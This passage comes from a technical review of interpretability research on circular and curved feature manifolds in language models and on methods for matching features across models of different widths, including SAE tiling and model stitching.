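Some evidence suggests that models also share relative geometry beyond tokens. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared the directions of 21 emotions in the hidden layers of five instruction-tuned models, whose parameter counts span about a factor of ten. The rank correlations between the models' cosines averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. But the researchers chose the emotions in advance and used the best layer of each model, so high agreement on 210 pairs of familiar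 concepts may not extend to the many features that nobody has named. Lee and colleagues also found that the alignment between output vectors carries over to hidden layers well enough to transfer steering vectors (directions added to activations to change a model's behaviour) between models.

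## Circles and curves: multidimensional features in language models

A feature with a single direction can only be stronger or weaker. This suits "this text is in French" but not the day of the week, which has seven values in a cycle. If the days are placed in order along a straight line, the first and last are far apart even though they are neighbours in the cycle. A model can keep all neighbouring days close by placing them around a circle in two dimensions. Such a circle is a feature manifold, a set of points in activation space that represent the values of one feature. If models store many features this way, comparing a narrow model with a wide one means matching circles and curves as well as single directions.

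### Features that don't split

One can always relabel two ordinary features as a single two-dimensional one, so the idea needs a stricter definition. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

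- a and b are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other
- a and b are never active on the same input

A multidimensional feature is reducible if it splits into lower-dimensional features that either vary independently or are never active together. Otherwise it is irreducible. If a model stores places as points on a map, that feature could be reducible to two one-dimensional features, latitude and longitude, provided they vary independently among the places in the text. A feature for dog breeds can meet the second condition if each breed has its own direction, since only one of those directions is active for any dog.

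A circle doesn't split like this, because its two coordinates depend on each other however one rotates the axes. On a unit circle, if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, and if the horizontal is 0, the vertical must be 1 or −1. Real features rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how close each candidate comes.

They also revise the superposition hypothesis. In their version, an activation is a sum of many sparse, irreducible features, each in its own small subspace, and these subspaces are nearly perpendicular.

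### Weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues searched for multidimensional features in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, starting from SAE latents. Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active for most of its points, and SAE training penalizes active latents. An SAE is therefore likely to learn many latents in the same plane, with similar directions. They grouped latents by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of each reconstruction.

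Researchers found groups in GPT-2 for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, while the first measured how strongly the feature was active. This strength sets the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. The researchers found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know whether more exist.

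To test whether models use the circles, researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, about as many as guessing would give (7 and 12).

The researchers then changed the day or month inside Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At the token for "Monday", for example, they replaced the activation's position on the circle with the position for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the model's score for the new answer was then 2.58 higher than its score for the old one, on average. Using the plane from the SAE search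 instead gave a difference of 2.01. At layer 6, that plane gave a difference of 2.32, while the researchers' original layer 8 circle had almost no effect.

These interventions show that the circle carries the day or month into the calculation, but not that the model adds by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an addition prompt, the model never output a month. It output the unconverted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers such as 114 as matches for 14.

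The addition takes place at layer 18, mostly in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. The circle was present in all layers at the token for the starting day or month. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

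Arithmetic does little to explain why a wider model would keep the month circle, at least if the model adds the way Llama 3.1 8B does. The circle more likely comes from correlations between the months in text.

### A curve that counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a feature with many more values, the number of characters since the last line break. To predict the next break in text with a fixed line length, a model has to keep this count itself because it receives tokens rather than characters.

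The researchers averaged the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for each character count from 1 to 150 in a line of text. The averages lie along a one-dimensional curve that twists through several dimensions, six of which contain 95% of the variance. Changing the count represented in those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

A straight line would be a poor way to store the count. If neighbouring counts must be a distance δ apart for the model to distinguish them, 150 counts span 149δ, so the largest ones need very long vectors. Normalization inside the transformer makes this worse by limiting how far apart vectors of different lengths can stay. Using 150 perpendicular directions would separate the counts well, but it would use 150 dimensions for one quantity. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 140, so a small error would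 look the same as a large one.

The curve ripples because it has to fit into a limited number of dimensions. Suppose each count's vector should ideally be similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, which is possible in 150 dimensions. In fewer dimensions, the best approximation keeps only the eigenvectors of the similarity table with the largest eigenvalues. For points on a closed loop, these are slow waves, as with the months. Leaving out the faster waves blurs the distinction between neighbours and makes the similarities overshoot their ideal values.

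For example, a model can represent points on a loop in five dimensions, one for a constant and four for the sines and cosines of the two slowest waves, all with equal weight. The cosine similarity between two points is 1 when they coincide, falls to 0 when they are a fifth of the loop apart, drops to −0.25, and then rises to 0.2 when they are on opposite sides. With seven dimensions, it first reaches 0 when the points are a seventh of the loop apart. Each extra wave uses two more dimensions and lets the model distinguish closer values.

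The vectors for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku show the same overshoot. Gurnee and colleagues also reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. The curve rippled more strongly when they added dimensions. A wider model with spare dimensions might therefore use a more curved path and count more precisely, but Gurnee and colleagues studied the curve in detail in only one model.

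Unlike the month circle in Llama 3.1 8B, this curve has a clear role in the computation. Some attention heads rotate it so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line length, which lets them detect that the end of the line is near. The highest cosine similarity between the directions for a count and a line length is about 0.25 before the rotation and almost 1 after it. A straight line doesn't allow this kind of rotation, so a wider model that detects line ends the same way would still need a curve.

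### Ring or spokes?

A smooth curve through the points for the seven days suggests that positions between them have meaning too. A point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where the phrases "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activation towards the previous and next day, respectively. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that distances along a fitted curve matched differences in the model's output, and that moving activations along the curve changed the output smoothly.

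In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the days of the week are seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. They moved the activation of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at constant speed at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When they did the same at layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. This can explain the earlier smooth result, since few layers remain after layer 28 to sharpen the differences.

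Time of day didn't fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle either. Clock times moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. When the researchers moved the activation halfway towards the next or previous day in prompts that asked for an hour, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction off the circle, one that separated late from early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

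When a prompt was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations instead stayed close to the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the uncertainty grew. When the two days were equally likely, activations were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt named one day with certainty. The lines from the centre to each day are the spokes in the paper's title.

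In natural web text, activations for the same day initially looked widely scattered, with a typical distance from the day's average of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removed the shift that the preceding text caused for all days, and the scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius. The activations then formed seven clusters in the same orientation.

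The tests of time, uncertainty and natural text are stronger evidence that the model represents weekdays discretely than the uneven response to steering, because it is not yet clear that low sensitivity to steering reliably marks a state the model uses. But weekdays are discrete concepts, so the result may not extend to colours or character counts. In the line-breaking model, neighbouring latents overlap, and most character counts activate two of them at once.

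The weekday circle is also less clearly irreducible because the days are discrete. If the seven days are equally common and each has a single position, a line through two of them contains 2/7 of the inputs. One coordinate is then zero for those inputs, which brings the feature closer to the second kind of reducible feature. On a continuous circle, almost no inputs lie exactly on any given line.

Seven discrete states are convenient for feature matching because researchers can pair each day with the same day and ignore the positions in between. Sensitivity along the circle was 3.71 times higher between days than at the days themselves in Llama 3.1 8B, 6.68 times higher in Mistral 7B and only 1.34 times higher in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL is also the narrowest of the three models, but it differs from the others in training data and design, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of width.

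### How SAE latents tile a curve

Two models can have the same manifold while their SAEs divide it differently. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an SAE can capture a manifold. A small group of latents can span the whole space that contains it, or each latent can cover only one region of it.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how this second solution, called tiling, can use more and more latents. They trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. With more latents, each covered a smaller arc, and the loss fell slightly. The loss could keep improving until there were dozens of latents on the circle.

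If the narrow model's SAE covers a circle with 8 latents and the wide model's SAE covers the same circle with 24, each latent in the narrow model has about three counterparts in the wide one. Even if both SAEs use 8 latents, they may not match one-to-one, because the two sets could be half a step apart. Each latent would then lie between two in the other set, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to both. The match rate between individual latents can therefore be low even if both models have the same circle. Comparing whole groups of latents, or the planes they span, avoids this problem.

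Tiling could also take up latents that an SAE would otherwise use for rarer features. In a theoretical model by Michaud and colleagues, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a manifold covered by n latents falls as n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, common manifolds take up most of the latents in a large dictionary. One simulated SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

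It is unclear how often this happens in practice. When the researchers let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, or four for a circle. A varying distance is probably more realistic, since Engels and colleagues found that the strength of the weekday feature varies. Even then, if the points are evenly spread around the circle, the data don't determine where the four latents point, so two SAEs could learn different axes.

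Michaud and colleagues also looked for nearly identical latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one they examined more closely, those neighbours never fired, so the pairs were not tiling a curve.

The line-breaking study found no runaway tiling either. In the main dictionary, ten latents covered the 150 character counts, and dictionaries of three sizes contained latents that responded to very similar ranges of counts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, anchors the tiling. A few latents did split by line length. All the dictionaries came from the same model, so the study compared dictionary sizes, not model widths.

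### The same manifold in models of different sizes

Changing a model's width could affect a manifold's shape, the number of dimensions it occupies and its position among other features. For example, a narrow and a wide model might both represent the months as a circle, but the wide model might add higher-frequency waves that bend the circle through six dimensions instead of two. The wide model might also make the circle perpendicular to the features for words such as "ski", which overlapped with it in the narrow model.

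These changes would cause different problems for matching. With extra waves, a linear map could take the wide model's curve to the narrow model's flat circle but not the reverse, because a linear map can't create the dimensions the circle lacks. A change of position would leave the curve intact but disrupt any method that identifies it by its overlaps with other features.

Few studies compare the same manifold across model sizes, and the most direct evidence concerns shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, tested language models on questions about time, such as which of three people was born first. For each candidate shape, they calculated the ideal distances between dates or durations, then looked for a linear projection of the activations into three dimensions that reproduced them.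 The error S is the sum of squared errors in the distances on held-out examples, divided by the sum of squared ideal distances. The scores below are −log S, so a higher score means a better fit.

| Question | Best shape in both models | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of calendar dates | Circle | 2.27 | 2.21 |
| Season of a date | Clusters | 6.85 | 6.42 |
| Length of an activity | Logarithmic line | 2.94 | 2.71 |
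| Frequency of an activity | Logarithmic line | 3.57 | 3.70 |
| Order of historical events | Semicircle | 1.99 | 2.07 |

On a logarithmic line, pairs of values with the same ratio are equally far apart, so one day and two days are as far apart as one year and two years. The shapes were also consistent in Llama 3.1 70B. In a separate test of the season question, clusters scored 7.03 in the 3B model, 6.63 in the 8B model and 6.05 in the 70B model. These models range in width from 3,072 to 8,192. The best shapes were mostly the same in Qwen and Gemma models.

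This is good evidence that the information about dates has a similar form at each size, but weaker evidence that the activations themselves have the same geometry. If every month had its own perpendicular direction, a linear projection could arrange the months equally well in a circle or a line. It is therefore more informative that the circle scored higher than the line, 2.27 to 1.85 in the 3B model and 2.21 to 1.73 in the 8B model. However, the scores for different shapes were often close, and Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated resampling to separate them.

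The models also differ in depth and training, and the 3B model may have inherited some of its shapes from the larger model that Meta pruned to make it.

Number embeddings provide more evidence that shapes recur, though mainly across model families. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the input embeddings of numbers in different language models share the same 63 dominant frequencies. These embeddings were also more similar between models than the embeddings of random word pieces. But models that share frequencies may still differ in what usable information they contain. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found these periodic patterns in transformers, other language models and classical word embeddings, while the numerical structure that a probe could recover varied with the architecture and the training data.

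The evidence on how the number of dimensions changes with scale is less direct. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that capturing 95% of the variance in a layer took more dimensions in larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B. But it also found that the subspace that stayed the same across contexts had fewer significant dimensions in the larger models.

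This study and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* both measured whole activations, which mix many features, so neither shows how many dimensions a single circle or curve occupies. The toy model results suggest that this depends on the training objective, since extra width removed the month circle in autoencoders but not in word embeddings.

There is the least evidence across model sizes on how these features are positioned relative to each other. Gupta and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the main direction for clock time lies at 88° to the weekday plane, so the two barely interfere. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the directions for the number of characters remaining on a line and the length of the next word are nearly perpendicular, so a simple linear boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. A wider model that uses the same method would probably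 keep this arrangement.

Other overlaps may have no such role and could shrink as models widen. If a feature's direction is random relative to a six-dimensional subspace, its component in that subspace has a typical length of √(6/m), where m is the model width. This is 0.09 at a width of 768 and 0.04 at 4,096. The character count may be an exception. It is active at nearly every token in line-broken text, so sharing its dimensions with other features would bring little benefit at any width.

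## What each matching method needs two models to share

The angles between a model's feature directions can change with width even if the features stay the same. Whether researchers can still match features between two models depends on the method. They can compare when features are active, compare the angles between directions, or fit a linear map from one model's activation space to the other's.

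When five independent features are equally rare and equally important, a model of width 2 arranges them as a regular pentagon, and a model of width 5 gives each one its own dimension. Each feature's direction in the narrow model has a cosine of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two, while all these cosines are 0 in the wide model. Both models represent the same features, so a perfect matching method would find five pairs.

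### Comparing activations

Activation matching runs both models on the same inputs and pairs features whose values rise and fall together. It doesn't compare directions, so the angles between features can differ across the two models. But it needs each feature's value, and a model with superposition stores these values as overlapping signals.

In the wide model, each value is one coordinate. In the narrow model, a ReLU readout along each direction, with a bias of −0.309, identifies every feature. When one feature is fully active, with a value of 1, its own readout is 0.691. Its neighbours' readouts are exactly 0, and the ReLU sets the other two to 0.

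The match is imperfect on realistic inputs. If each feature is active 5% of the time, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a feature's readouts in the two models correlate at about 0.92. The narrow readout misses values below 0.309, and it makes errors when more than one feature is active, which happens in about 10% of nonempty inputs. For example, if two features that aren't neighbours are both fully active, their directions add up to 0.618 times the direction of the feature between them. The readout is then nonzero only for that middle feature.

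Without the ReLU, the method would work much worse. The best linear readout of the pentagon recovers 40% of each feature's variance, a correlation of 0.63.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, proved that activation matching is perfect if both models encode the same sparse features, their encodings roughly preserve distances between sparse inputs, and the recovery method is exact. They then trained pairs of toy models of equal width on 64 features, using different random seeds. Few neurons in one model had a good counterpart in the other, even for features that both represented. When they matched SAE latents instead of neurons, the score rose sharply at widths 16 and 32. It fell at width 8, possibly because the two models had few features in common.

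In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu and colleagues tested how much width this recovery needs. They trained SAEs with access to the true feature values and used one system's recovered latents to predict the other's activations. The prediction was nearly perfect above a width of about k ln(n/k), where k of the n features are active at once. With 10 of 1,000 features active, that width is about 46 dimensions. SAEs trained without the true values predicted almost as well, although the researchers helped them by setting the dictionary size to the true number of features.

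Activation matching also needs inputs that line up, which is easiest when the models share a tokenizer. For models with different tokenizers, *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) splits each model's tokens into windows that cover the same text and compares activations at the end of each window.

The method can also wrongly match two different features that always occur together, because they have the same activation pattern. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that similarity in activation and similarity in direction don't constrain each other, even for dictionaries that reconstruct the activations exactly. Two latents can fire together along perpendicular directions, or share a direction and never fire together. The paper also considers a causal measure, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent is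 removed. It defines this measure within one model, but the measure could in principle work across widths, because models with the same vocabulary have comparable outputs.

### Comparing angles

A method that compares Gram matrices needs the features to have the same relative angles in both models. The pentagon doesn't meet this requirement, because the cosines between different features are all 0 in the wide model. Since these cosines don't vary, they can't be correlated with the narrow model's cosines. They don't help to pair the features either, since all 120 possible pairings fit equally well.

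Similarity scores that include the diagonal of the Gram matrix can still be fairly high. Liu and colleagues derived a score of 0.63 for the pentagon and the five axes when features are independent and have equal variance. They also found that two systems that share only some of their features can score higher than two that share all of them, if the second pair is more compressed.

Two models of the same width can have different angles between the same features. Five identical features can go around a pentagon in 12 distinct orders, counting rotations and reflections as the same. Suppose that two training runs arrive at their orders independently. One of the 12 possible orders for the second run matches the first run's order, so the cosines have a correlation of 1. Another turns every pair of neighbours into non-neighbours, for a correlation of −1. The correlation is 0.2 for five of the other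 orders and −0.2 for the remaining five. A low correlation between models of different widths is therefore weak evidence that width matters, unless runs of the same width agree better. Correlations in the data can improve agreement between runs of the same width, as they did in the cyclic toy models of Stevinson and colleagues.

Another method pairs features by activation, then compares their angles. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* for models of different widths, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose activations correlated most with its own. They then compared the arrangement of the paired directions using measures that ignore rotation, with random pairings as a baseline.

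This avoids having to find the pairs from the angles, but the score covers only the pairs left after filtering. Lan and colleagues dropped latents that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and kept only pairs whose top tokens shared a keyword. A score above the random baseline shows that the arrangements are related, but they could still differ substantially.

### Mapping one space onto the other

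Researchers can fit a linear map between two models without first listing their features. They run both models on the same text and find the matrix that best predicts one model's activations from the other's. They can then use the matrix to map a feature direction from the source model into the other and look for its counterpart. This works if the source model keeps the relevant dimensions separate.

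In the example, the wide model's activation is the list of feature values x and the narrow model's is Wx, so W maps wide to narrow exactly. It takes each axis to the pentagon corner for the same feature.

The reverse map has to produce five dimensions from two. The five directions are spread evenly over the plane, so WWᵀ is 5/2 times the identity, and the best linear map is

T = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹ = (2/5)Wᵀ

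It sends the first feature's direction to (0.4, 0.124, −0.324, −0.324, 0.124), where the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The cosine between them is √(2/5), or about 0.63. For n directions spread evenly over m dimensions, the cosine is

√(m/n)

If the directions aren't spread evenly, each feature's cosine is the square root of its leverage, so features with more room transfer better.

Whether a cosine of 0.63 counts as a match depends on the matching rule. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.7 to decide which features two dictionaries share. At that threshold, all five features in the example fail, and a narrow model would need about half as many dimensions as features to pass. A rule that picks the closest candidate would pair all five correctly, because each mapped vector's cosines with the other features are only 0.20 and −0.51.

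Real wide models also use superposition, so suppose that both models spread n independent features of equal variance evenly, over m₁ dimensions in the narrow model and m₂ in the wide one. In the best case, the narrow model's subspace lies inside the wide model's, as in the calculation for token vectors. The cosine from narrow to wide is then again √(m₁/m₂), and the map from wide to narrow is still exact. If the two arrangements are unrelated, the cosine from narrow to wide is only about √(m₁/n), which is 0.12 for 50,000 features and a narrow width of 768.

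Unrelated arrangements cause the same problem when the models have equal width. Suppose two models each arrange the same five features in a pentagon, but features that are neighbours in one pentagon are not neighbours in the other. The best linear map between the models is zero, so it transfers no information about the features, although each model can identify all five on its own.

Correlated features may transfer better, because the map only has to work for combinations of features that occur. But *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE transferred from a small model to a larger one can only detect and write features within a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model's width.

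A nonlinear map can do more than a linear one. In the pentagon, applying the ReLU readout, rescaling the result and placing each value on its own axis reproduces the wide model's activation exactly whenever a single feature is fully active. Ognev and colleagues tried something similar with four language models of about a billion parameters, training a shared dictionary with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Encoding one model's activations in this sparse code and decoding them for another worked better than the best linear map with a constant for all twelve ordered pairs.

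That comparison somewhat favours the sparse code. All the models, including the target, influenced which latents were active, and the training directly rewarded reconstruction across models. The comparison shows that a good sparse translation exists, but not that separately trained dictionaries would produce it.

### Do scaling laws rule out shared features?

All three methods assume that the two models have features in common. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that this assumption conflicts with superposition. The argument starts from an earlier finding about scaling laws, that a transformer's loss depends mostly on its number of parameters and only weakly on its shape. Katta compares two models trained on the same data, with equal numbers of parameters and equal loss:

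| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | m | 2m |
| Layers | ℓ | ℓ/4 |
| Parameters (up to a constant) | m²ℓ | m²ℓ |
| Total features | F | F |
| Features per layer | F/ℓ | 4F/ℓ |
| Features per dimension | F/(mℓ) | 2F/(mℓ) |

Model B has to fit twice as many features into each dimension. By a result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, the number of features per dimension is limited to roughly

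1/(−p log p)

where p is the probability that a feature is active. Katta treats this limit as the actual number, so Model B needs sparser features. If Model A's features are active 1% of the time, Model B's would have to be active about 0.4% of the time. But how often a feature occurs depends on the data, which are the same for both models. Katta concludes that either superposition isn't the full story or the two models don't learn the same features.

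The premise about shape holds reasonably well within limits. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted the losses of the Chinchilla models with separate terms for width and depth, c_m/m and c_ℓ/ℓ. The best ratio of width to depth was about 64, and ratios from 20 to 180 raised the loss by less than 5% of its reducible part. Katta's example needs an eightfold change in this ratio, which just fits within that range. By their formula, ratios of about 21 and 171 give the same loss for the same number of parameters.

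Outside that range, shape matters more. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) found that a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. Fahim and Karim attribute the gap to the deeper model's shape, though it was also slightly smaller.

However, two models with the same loss don't necessarily have the same features. In Liu and Gore's formula, limited width accounts for about six sevenths of the loss that depends on shape in the model with a ratio of 21, and about three sevenths in the model with a ratio of 171. Limited depth accounts for the rest. Because the sources of loss differ in this way, one model could represent features that the other lacks.

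The weakest step is probably the assumption that features are divided evenly among layers. Each transformer layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so a feature written in an early layer can persist for many layers. If every layer held all F features, Model A would have F/m features per dimension and Model B only F/(2m). The wider model would then need less superposition, and the conflict would disappear. Real models probably fall between these two cases. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated the number of features in each layer of Pythia-70M and found that it rises in early layers, falls in the middle and rises again later.

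Katta also treats an upper bound on superposition as an equality. Elhage and colleagues use the same result only as a bound, and a model below it can pack its features more densely without making them sparser. For example, the fully represented toy models of Guo and colleagues ranged from about 29 features per dimension to 7 at the same sparsity.

It's reasonable to treat sparsity as a property of the data for a fixed feature such as "this text is in French", but less safe for an average over a layer's features. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) estimated sparsity in four sizes of BERT, an early language model. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest, and sparsity fell through the following layers before rising near the end. Two models that represent different features in a layer can therefore differ in average sparsity there, even with the same data.

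Katta suggests that the number of features might grow with the square of the width, as the number of parameters does, and thinks this would require a different kind of compression. But a limit on computing features could have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues review a result on networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any task in certain families of logical functions. Such a network can have at most on the order of m²/log m outputs, where m is its width. If this kind of limit applies to language models, doubling a layer's width lets it compute almost four times as many new features, which is about what Model B needs. The theorem covers artificial tasks, so this is only a possible explanation.

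Katta's argument therefore doesn't show that superposition and shared features are incompatible, but it does raise a practical problem for matching. A model with a quarter of the layers has to do more in each one, so a feature from layer 8 of the deep model might have its counterpart in layer 2 of the shallow model or at a different stage altogether. Failing to match a feature between two particular layers doesn't mean the other model lacks it.

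### When geometry is the obstacle

A match can also fail because the narrow model lacks the feature, because the geometry obscures it, or because the dictionary doesn't include it. A similarity score alone can't distinguish these causes.

A feature is absent from a layer if no readout, linear or nonlinear, can predict it better than a guess that ignores the activations. A weak linear readout doesn't prove absence. For 50,000 independent features of equal variance at a width of 768, the best linear readout would explain only about 1.5% of each feature's variance on average, even if a nonlinear one could recover them. A readout can also succeed by relying on other features that usually occur alongside the one in question, so researchers would have to test it on inputs where this correlation doesn't hold.

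Geometry blocks a match in the strictest sense when the narrow model gives the same activation for inputs that the wide model keeps apart. This happens in the pentagon when two non-neighbouring features are active, because their sum is identical to a weaker activation of the feature between them. A merged pair of correlated features is a more serious case. Liu and colleagues count the loss of such a distinction as a real difference between systems. Neither activation matching nor a better dictionary can recover it.

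More often, perhaps, the geometry defeats only one method. If a nonlinear readout recovers a feature in both models but its angles or its linear map don't match, the overlaps are a plausible cause. To blame the change in width, one would also want to see that:

- pairs of models with different widths fail more often than pairs with the same width and different seeds
- the models have the same depth and training data
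- among equally common features, those with less room or more altered overlaps fail more often

The last possible cause of a failed match is the dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse a case where one SAE has a single latent for a feature and another splits the feature among several latents that are never active together. With two equal parts, each has an activation similarity of 0.71 with the original latent. With three, the similarity is 0.58, which is below a threshold of 0.7 even though the model hasn't changed. Training two dictionaries on the same model can expose this problem. If they don't match each other on a feature, then a failure to match that feature between models of different widths isn't good evidence about geometry.

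## Linear maps between small and large language models

Linear maps between small and large language models work fairly well, although the results vary a lot from feature to feature. In the pentagon example, a linear map from the narrow model to the wide one partly mixes up features that the wide model keeps apart, and one might expect much worse in language models because they pack in many more features. Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed test in their paper on model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another.

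### Stitching two sizes together

They used three pairs of models: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each pair, they picked a layer in the small model and then the layer in the large model whose activations correlated best with it. Both models read the same web text. If a is the small model's activation at a token and b is the large model's, the map T↑ predicts b from a, and T↓ predicts a from b. Both maps are affine, which means that they multiply by a matrix and add a constant vector. Chen and colleagues trained them together to minimize

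L = ‖T↑(a) − b‖² + ‖T↓(b) − a‖² + α‖T↓(T↑(a)) − a‖² + α‖T↑(T↓(b)) − b‖²

where each term is a mean squared error. The first two terms reward accurate predictions. The last two are the inversion penalty, which rewards maps that undo each other, and the researchers set its weight α to 1. Without this penalty, a round trip shrinks whatever the maps predict poorly. If a linear prediction explains half of a direction's variance each way, for example, the round trip returns only half of the original value.

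To test the maps, the researchers ran one model up to the chosen layer, mapped its activation into the other model and let that model's remaining layers predict the next token. In a third test, they mapped the large model's activation down and back up again. The table gives the loss in each case, with the increase over the normal loss of the model that makes the prediction:

| Pair | Widths | Small to large | Large to small | Large to small and back |
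|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 512 and 768 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 768 and 1,024 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2,304 and 3,584 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.07 on its own, and mapping its activations into GPT-2 medium barely changed that. The larger model's later layers could use the information in those activations but couldn't supply what was missing from them. In Gemma, mapping from the 2B model to the larger one gave a higher loss than the 2B model's own 2.52, so the map also lost information that the small model would have used.

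### Carrying a dictionary across

The same maps can move an SAE from the small model to the large one. The first map takes the large model's activation down to the small model's space, the small model's SAE reconstructs it there, and the second map takes the reconstruction back up. Let P↓ and P↑ be the matrices of the two maps, and let E and D be the SAE's encoder and decoder matrices, where the columns of D are the latents' directions. Because both maps are affine, the three steps are equivalent to a single SAE for the large model, with encoder EP↓ and decoder P↑D. Each latent's new direction is P↑ times its old one, and the maps' constant vectors change only the SAE's biases.

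The SAE for Gemma 2 2B left 21% of the variance in that model's activations unexplained, and the transferred version left 42% unexplained in the 9B model. Unexplained variance rose from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 17% to 52% for Pythia. In GPT-2, replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction also raised the prediction loss, by 0.08 in the small model and by 0.96 in the medium one.

One reason is the rank limit. A transferred SAE can use only as many dimensions as the small model has, so for Gemma it cannot use 1,280 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions, however many latents it has. If a feature of the large model points in a random direction, the closest direction a transferred latent could have is at a cosine of about √(m₁/m₂) to it, where m₁ and m₂ are the widths of the small and large models. This is 0.80 for the Gemma pair, but it would fall to 0.5 if the large model were four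 times as wide as the small one.

The round trips in the table suggest that the rank limit isn't the main problem at these sizes. A round trip uses the same rank-limited upward map but starts from the large model's own activations. For Gemma it raised the loss by 13%, compared with 39% when the activations came from the small model. So the limit can account for at most about a third of the damage in Gemma, and less in the other two pairs. Most of the damage seems to arise because the small model's activations lack information that the large model's later layers need, or contain it in a form that a linear map can't use.

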